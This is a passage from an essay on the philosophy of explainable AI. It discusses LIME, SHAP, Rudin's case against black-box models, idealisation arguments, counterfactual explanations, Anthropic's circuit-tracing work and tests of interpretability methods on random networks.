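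LIME can still be useful. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages that were not in its training data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the messages' headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A developer can then delete the word from some messages and see whether the program changes its answer. LIME's explanation has then led to a true claim about the program, even though the program does not calculate LIME's weighted sum.

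### Rudin's objection

Ribeiro and his co-authors admit that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful to a system unless it describes the whole system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses this to object to explaining a system with a simpler model. If a simple model matched the system perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the system. A simple model of a system that people do need must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the system 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so in her view users can trust neither the simple model nor the system.

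This argument is too hasty, because users can see whether the two models agree on any particular decision. Rudin's more serious objection is that they can agree for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and ProPublica's model assumed that COMPAS combines its factors linearly, which it does not seem to do. Whether the scores are fair to black defendants is a separate question.

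Suppose a secret score counts people as high-risk if they have more than three previous arrests, and in the available records these happen to be exactly the people from one town. The rule "people from that town are high-risk" then matches the score in every recorded case but is wrong about how the score works. Using it to explain the score is the same mistake as explaining a shop owner's price by his customers' elasticity when he sets it by habit. With the score, though, the mistake is easy to expose, because changing a person's town but not their arrests leaves the result the same.

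Outsiders could not do this freely with COMPAS because its owner keeps the calculation secret. Based on the documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the calculation if the company published it. Secrecy and complexity both make a system opaque, but only complexity creates a need for a simpler model.

Rudin wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that people can read in the first place. One of her examples came from a program that searches for short lists of rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if that person is:

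- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can also see that the list leaves out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

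Rudin suggests a law against using an opaque system for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. The case for such a law is strong when the data consist of a few dozen meaningful facts about each person, and Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model. But neural networks are much more accurate than readable models at translating text or recognising objects in photographs, and no short list of rules could replace a language model. People who want to understand such systems have to explain them some other way.

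### Whether a stand-in is like the ideal gas law

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that people can learn a good deal from a stand-in, even though it works differently from the system and sometimes gives different outputs. The assumptions behind the ideal gas law are also false, but students who learn it understand gases better.

Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods have the same benefits as scientific idealisations. They make the explanation simple enough to follow, and they draw attention to one pattern of causes among many. They also show which factors make no difference, as Strevens thinks a model does when it treats molecules as having no size. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, it indicates that the rest of the picture did not affect the system's answer.

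The comparison is weakest on this last point. Physicists can calculate when it is safe to ignore the size of molecules, but someone looking at a greyed-out photograph usually can't tell why LIME left a patch out. The patch may have made no difference, or LIME may have reached its limit on the number of patches. The omission reflects something true about the system only in the first case.

For Fleisher, a LIME explanation succeeds only if it has high fidelity, meaning that the stand-in's outputs closely match the system's. He treats the three benefits as evidence of a good idealisation, not proof. He requires strict truth only when someone is owed a justification. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, income must be what drove the decision.

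Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection to an idealisation, but wants a way to tell successful idealisations from deceptive ones. One of her examples of a failed idealisation comes from a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This put too much of the blame on farmers, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

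Sullivan's test asks what an explanation is for, whether its way of simplifying suits that purpose, whether it passes an experimental check, and whether its users understand its limits. For the check, she draws three possible rules from Strevens's work:

- *Matching*: the stand-in gives the same output as the system for every input.
- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that the stand-in treats as irrelevant leaves the system's decision unchanged.
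- *Probability*: one of the other rules holds often enough.

In the town example, the false rule matches every recorded case but fails the elimination test, because it treats previous arrests as irrelevant when removing them would change the score. Elimination is the better test of an explanation because it tests whether the stand-in correctly identifies the difference-makers. It can be awkward to apply, however. A tester can simply delete a word from a message, but an applicant must have some income, so the tester has to substitute another figure, and the result may depend on whether that figure is zero or the average.

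LIME does badly on these rules, and so does SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the features. Sullivan cites work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method did not quite reach 85 per cent agreement with the system, and LIME often scored lower. She thinks even 80 per cent may be too low to show that a method has found the causes of a decision. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but researchers have built systems for which LIME and SHAP fail to reveal the feature that matters most, which suggests that neither passes reliably.

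She considers using several methods together as one remedy, as chemists use incompatible models of the same chemical bond. An attack designed to fool LIME, for instance, did not work on SHAP, though attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. Combining methods could help engineers checking a system, but it is less promising for a loan applicant, who may get conflicting explanations and no rule for choosing among them.

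Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, prefers a single simple model of the whole system, such as a short decision tree. He compares such models with the very simple ones that scientists use, including Schelling's checkerboard. A tree gives users a general idea of what the system can do, but it can be unstable, because slightly different training data may change the first question in the tree and every question after it.

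### True of the score but bad advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. It doesn't involve fitting a simple model. Supporters say that such explanations cannot be false, because they come from running the system itself.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves anyone who scores at least 8. The applicant with an income of $20,000 and three years in the job would have got the loan with an income of about $26,700, or with four years in the job. Both statements are true, but to report only the smallest change, someone has to decide whether an extra $6,700 of income is a smaller change than an extra year in the job. Sullivan locates the idealisation in this selection.

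The applicant may also want to know what to do next. If he moves to a better-paid job, his years in the current job fall to zero, and so does his score. The explanation was right about the score but wrong about what would happen if he followed it, because changing his pay also changed his years in the job. Sullivan therefore separates questions about how a system works from questions about how its inputs depend on one another in the world. An explanation must address the second kind if it offers advice, but not if it is meant only to describe the system. Yet she cites a survey finding that most research on such advice does not try to model those dependencies.

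Good advice can also be a poor explanation. If a bank refused an applicant mainly because of their sex, useful advice would not mention it, since the applicant can't act on it. If the bank presented that advice as the reason for the refusal, it would be hiding discrimination.

### A language model with some of its parts replaced

LIME imitates only a system's outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, describes a stand-in that also imitates many of a system's internal steps.

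In each layer of a language model, a step called attention moves information between words, and a block of artificial neurons then transforms it. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of these blocks using a larger set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers then replaced the neurons with these features, kept the original's attention steps, and called the result a replacement model.

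For a small language model with 18 layers, the best replacement had the same most likely next word as the original only about half the time. So the researchers correct the replacement for each text they study. At every layer, they add an error term equal to what the features failed to reproduce, and they fix the attention at its values in the original. The corrected version then gives exactly the original's output.

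The researchers' corrections guarantee this perfect match, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right. Adding 6 to the weighted sum for the applicant with *x* = 4 and *y* = 6 would also give the correct score of 24, but it would not show that the lender multiplies. The error terms have no interpretation, so an explanation is incomplete to the extent that the answer depends on them. Because the attention is held fixed, the explanation also leaves out why the model moved information from one word to another.

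The researchers can then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), gives an example from a version of Claude. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer. The graph also shows a more direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin".

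To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features were difference-makers, but it does not show that they were the only ones, or that "Texas" describes exactly what they respond to. The researchers also wrote that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, so the published examples are successes rather than a typical sample.

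Researchers have some choice in how finely they divide a network into features. If they use a larger set, one feature may split into several narrower ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a problem only for those who expect to find a single correct division. Biologists explain the body in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and no one level is the true one. The paper recommends judging a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. More than one explanation can then be right, but each must still be right about the causes it describes.

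### Finding explanations in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

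The paper's main remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and compare. One experiment used BERT, an older language model, and sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative reviews using the network's internal numbers. At every layer the probe did much better than guessing. They then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

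*p* = (1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) / 101.

A small *p* means that random networks rarely match the trained one. If nine of them did, *p* would be 10/101, or about 10 per cent. This test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. A random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, and a probe can use those words to judge whether a review is positive. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the trained network beat the random ones, but only in its middle layers.

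These results show that a probe's success is weak evidence that BERT learned anything about positive and negative reviews, though they don't rule out that it did. The test is also lenient, since an explanation could beat every random network and still be wrong about the trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a stand-in model that has to answer a stated set of questions about the system. The explanation's error is the average difference between its answers and the system's. Researchers should report this error and its uncertainty, and check whether a quite different explanation would do equally well.

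The lender's score shows why the choice of questions matters. A single question that changes both income and years can reveal the difference between the weighted sum and the true formula, which any number of questions that change only one of them would miss.

A similar difficulty arises in networks when two parts can each produce the same output. Disabling only one changes nothing, because the other compensates, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Disabling both shows that they do matter, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to try. Exhaustive studies of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and preferring the simplest did not always narrow them to one.

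### Which answers to the paradox carry over

Friedman's defence of false assumptions does not help here, because a bank can find out what its system will decide by running it. A simpler model that is useful only for predicting the system's outputs might save computing time, but it has no other advantage over the original.

Mäki's comparison of false assumptions to experimental controls works better for networks than for economic models, because someone studying a network can actually hold everything else fixed while changing one input or feature. Experiments can therefore test whether a simpler model of the network is right about one cause. Isolating a single cause can still mislead, because parts of a network can compensate for one another.

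Alexandrova's account closely fits the work on language models. The graph suggests a causal hypothesis, for example that the Texas features led to the answer "Austin", and the researchers test it on the original model. If the hypothesis passes, it can explain the answer without including any of the replacement model's falsehoods.

Sugden's appeal to credibility is less convincing here, because a person can find an explanation believable even when the network it describes has learned nothing, as the tests on random networks show. Sugden could reply that the explanation must also be similar to the real system. But researchers can check that similarity directly in a network, so they have little reason to rely on how believable the explanation seems.

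Grüne-Yanoff's how-possibly explanations are also less useful when the original system is available to examine. Knowing one way a system could have refused a loan helps an engineer looking for things to test, but the applicant needs to know how it actually did so.

Páez identifies a limit to all these comparisons. In science, a simple model and a detailed one usually describe the same thing, so physicists can check both the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation against a gas. A simpler model used to explain a bank's system describes only that system, which may itself be wrong about the people it scores.

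### From the network to the world

Scientists increasingly use these methods to learn about nature. They train a network to predict some phenomenon, explain the network, and take the explanation as a clue to how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this last step does not follow, even if the network predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the network perfectly. A faithful explanation shows how the network produces its accurate predictions, but nature may produce the outcome differently.

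Suppose the lender's score predicted exactly who would repay, and everybody knew that it was income multiplied by years in the job. Staying in a job might still do nothing to make people repay, and good health might help them both stay in a job and repay. Examining the network's inner workings further would not settle this because, as Oh and Jin point out, a more detailed account of them gives more information about the network.

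They conclude that explaining a network cannot by itself give a how-actually explanation of the phenomenon. It can suggest how-possibly explanations, but even these need support from established theory, evidence from similar systems or a possible experiment. Otherwise, scientists cannot tell a real clue from an accident of the training data.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call a model interpretable if people can follow how it works, and explainable if they can connect it to what they already know about the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be just as easy to follow with the wrong value for the gravitational constant, and only measurements of real bodies show which value is right.

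Rudin describes a medical case that shows what this outside knowledge contributes. Researchers found that a network that read chest X-rays was using the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images and described the X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word could help the network predict disease. An accurate explanation of the network would have to mention the word, but doctors know without further research that it does not make anyone ill. If the network had relied on an unfamiliar pattern in the lungs, they would have had to study patients to find out whether the pattern was related to the disease.
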